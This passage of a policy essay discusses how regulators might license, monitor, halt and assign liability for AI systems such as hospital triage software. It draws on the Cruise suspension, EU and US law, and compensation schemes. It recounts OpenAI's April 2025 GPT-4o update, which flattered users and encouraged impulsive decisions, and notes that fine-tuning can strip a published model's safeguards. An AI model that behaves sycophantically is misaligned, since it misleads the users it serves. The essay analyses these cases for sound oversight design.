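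Suppose the software doubles the number of missed patients from 12 to 24 per 1,000. The average monthly score is then about 2, which would often lead to a reduction but not a halt. The regulator should also score the running totals. After three months these would be about 72 and 36 missed patients, and the score would be 36 / √108, or about 3.5, enough for a halt. A real rule would need somewhat higher limits, because checking the totals repeatedly produces more false alarms and hospitals differ from one another by more than chance.

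The regulator also has to decide how much extra harm it would tolerate. Suppose the software group misses 15 patients and the other group misses 10. The best estimate is 5 extra misses per 1,000, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 fewer to 15 more. If 12 extra misses would be intolerable, the best estimate is below the limit but the interval extends above it. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting a larger sample when the interval overlaps the limit, and the warning level requires that here.

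Eventually the waiting hospitals will want the software too. The regulator could keep a comparison group by having a few randomly chosen hospitals work without it for some weeks each year. If no hospital can go without the software, the regulator has to use a cautious absolute limit instead, such as the lowest plausible figure for the nurses, even though this might halt software that was saving lives.

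### How California stopped Cruise

Some events justify stopping a system without calculating rates. On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise staff met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the company didn't mention the dragging. The officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shown them the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars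 were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

A car that can't tell that someone is trapped beneath it has a dangerous defect, however rare such crashes are, so the department didn't need to know how often human drivers drag pedestrians. Even without a baseline, a regulator can therefore list events in the permit that will lead to immediate suspension.

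Cruise could still test with a safety driver during the suspension, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department set no end date and told the company what it had to do to get the permits back.

But the rule depended on information the company held. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for 22 days after the crash, and for half that time the department didn't have the full video. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that its crash report to the federal road-safety agency had left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of oversight. The agency had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. These were small sums for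 a company losing billions of dollars. The suspension hurt far more, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The threat of losing a permit is probably the best reason for its holder to report honestly.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually candid about what went wrong.

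The company began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. It had missed the problem because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related behaviour. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company gave the trial results more weight.

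A stop rule based on customer ratings would have failed here, because flattery can raise ratings. A regulator needs at least one measure that gets worse as the harm grows. The regulator could also let named reviewers trigger the warning level when they suspect a problem that no test measures. OpenAI similarly promised to block launches based on such judgements, even when the metrics look good.

If OpenAI had published the weights of that version, people who preferred the flattering model could have kept it even after OpenAI released a better one. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards by training it further. A stop rule for such models is therefore useful only before publication, and its limit needs a wide margin. Raman and colleagues suggest that the limit for dangerous abilities might be set at about halfway to the level of a human expert. A developer could also offer the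 model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, while it can still withdraw the model.

### Expiry dates and changes to the model

When a permit expires, the operator has to justify renewal with results from real use, whereas a regulator that wants to revoke a permit usually has to build a case against the operator. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. That may suit a medical scanner, but a language model could be several generations out of date by then. A one-year permit would suit the triage software better, since it allows time for 12 monthly comparisons.

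An expiry date is a credible threat only if users can manage without the system. If the hospitals have dismissed their triage nurses, letting the permit lapse could endanger more patients than renewing it. The permit should therefore require the hospitals to keep enough trained staff to take over, and to have them practise doing so.

The permit also has to deal with changes to the model. Reviewing every change would delay repairs, but ignoring changes would let a company replace the approved system piece by piece. American medical device law offers a compromise: since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes might bring. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new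 application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

For triage software, the plan might allow retraining on recent patients if the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of 5,000. The company should test all its changes together. OpenAI found that several changes in its April update had each looked beneficial, but together seemed to have produced the sycophancy. The plan also has to cover suppliers, because if a triage company builds on another firm's general-purpose model, that model may change overnight.

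### Reporting incidents

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. But Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the duties that move to late 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay. The omnibus amendments also strengthen the EU's AI Office. It will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and, as Orrick notes, receive serious incident reports.

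A California law signed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so a regulator would not learn about missed patients in an emergency department through either one.

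The European reporting duty is weak where there is no baseline, because it generally applies once the provider finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider can easily recognise such a link if its software tells a nurse to send home a patient with obvious signs of a heart attack, but it may never recognise one in a gradual rise in wrongful loan refusals. A permit can avoid this problem by listing events that the operator must report whatever the cause, such as every patient rated non-urgent who dies within a day. The operator should also report how many people used the system, because a count of deaths is hard to interpret without that number.

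### Who pays

The simplest way to make sure money is available is to require a bond, which the operator deposits before it starts and loses if it leaves damage unrepaired. American law has required bonds from surface coal mines since 1977. But some states accepted a promise backed by the company's own finances instead of a deposit, and several of the largest coal companies that had made such promises went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, so a bond is useful only if the operator can't spend the money. On the seabed, even a full deposit couldn't restore the nodules, though it could pay for monitoring and compensation.

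Insurance spreads the cost of harm among many operators, and an insurer may refuse to cover a careless one. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to measure. Some insurers are trying out policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. An insurer that doesn't know how often a harm will occur may charge a high premium or exclude that harm from coverage. Losses from a catastrophe can exceed what any insurer could pay, and governments sometimes cover the rest, as they do for nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for private AI companies whose products may not serve a clear public purpose.

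A compensation fund collects money from a whole industry and pays victims without a conventional lawsuit. The United States set one up for vaccine injuries in 1986, paid for by a small tax on each dose. The program presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appears within a set time. Victims usually need less proof than in court, but a fund gives each company less reason to be careful unless companies with worse records pay more.

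In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber noted that if a mining company can't pay for all the damage and its sponsoring state has done everything the law requires, there may be nobody liable for the rest. The Chamber suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund to fill this gap.

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This helps victims who can't show what a developer did wrong inside a complicated model. But they still have to prove that the system caused their injury, and they may need the baseline to do that.

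### How a missing baseline defeats a claim

Suppose the software misses 30 gravely ill patients in a year, and each of them sues. In an ordinary civil case, each has to show that the software more likely than not caused the injury. If the nurses would have missed b patients, the share of the 30 misses that the software added is

(30 − b) / 30

| Patients the nurses would have missed | Share added by the software | If courts relied on this figure alone |
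|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | All 30 would win |
| 14 | 53% | All 30 would win |
| 16 | 47% | All 30 would lose |
| 25 | 17% | All 30 would lose |

If nobody counted the nurses' errors, b could be any of these numbers, and the claimants lose because they can't show that b was below 15. The formula may also understate their case, because if the software caught some patients whom the nurses would have missed, it caused more than 30 − b of the misses. A particular patient may have better evidence, such as a note describing crushing chest pain that any trained nurse would have acted on. People with diffuse injuries, such as a refused loan or worsening depression, seldom have such clear evidence.

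Under a rebuttable presumption, the claimant has to show that they were exposed to the system and suffered the kind of harm it could cause, and the operator then has to prove that something else was responsible. For example, if an American coal miner has worked underground for at least 15 years and has a totally disabling lung condition, the law presumes that black lung disease is the cause unless the other side can show otherwise.

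Europe is moving partly in this direction. A revised EU product liability directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This is easier than full proof, but a claimant with no baseline might still struggle to show that causation is likely. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but, as Tran notes, the EU never adopted it.

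A full presumption can make the operator pay too much. If the nurses would have missed 25 of the 30 patients but nobody had counted their errors, the hospitals might have to compensate all 30. A court could instead award each patient a share of their loss equal to the estimated chance that the software caused it, but estimating that chance requires a baseline. The presumption does encourage operators to measure, as an unfavourable assumption does at the permit stage, because thirty claims of £200,000 would cost £6 million, far more than counting errors for a few months. For harms that nobody knows how to measure, a compensation fund is probably fairer.

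### Costs and new companies

Heavy liability can drive useful products off the market. Congress created the vaccine fund because lawsuits had led most American manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine to stop making it. A company facing a similar presumption might decide not to sell triage software to hospitals, even if the software would save lives.

Monitoring also costs small companies more per hospital. If senior doctors spend five minutes on each of the 2,000 patients they re-rank every month, the work takes about 167 hours a month, or £200,000 a year at £100 an hour. Split between six hospitals using the software, that is about £33,000 each. A company with 600 hospitals could use a sample of the same size for about £330 each. Bonds also tend to cost small companies more, because large firms can usually borrow at lower rates.

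There is some evidence that such costs keep companies out. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, and a permit scheme for consequential AI would affect far fewer products. Still, a regulator that ignored this effect could end up supervising only two or three very large companies, and would find it hard to suspend any of them.

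The regulator can reduce the burden by running one monitoring programme for all triage systems and basing each company's fee, bond and insurance on its number of patients. A new company might start with a permit for 5,000 patients and a small bond, then expand as its results come in. Its stop rule should be as strict as any other company's, because a missed heart attack is just as dangerous when the software comes from a small company.
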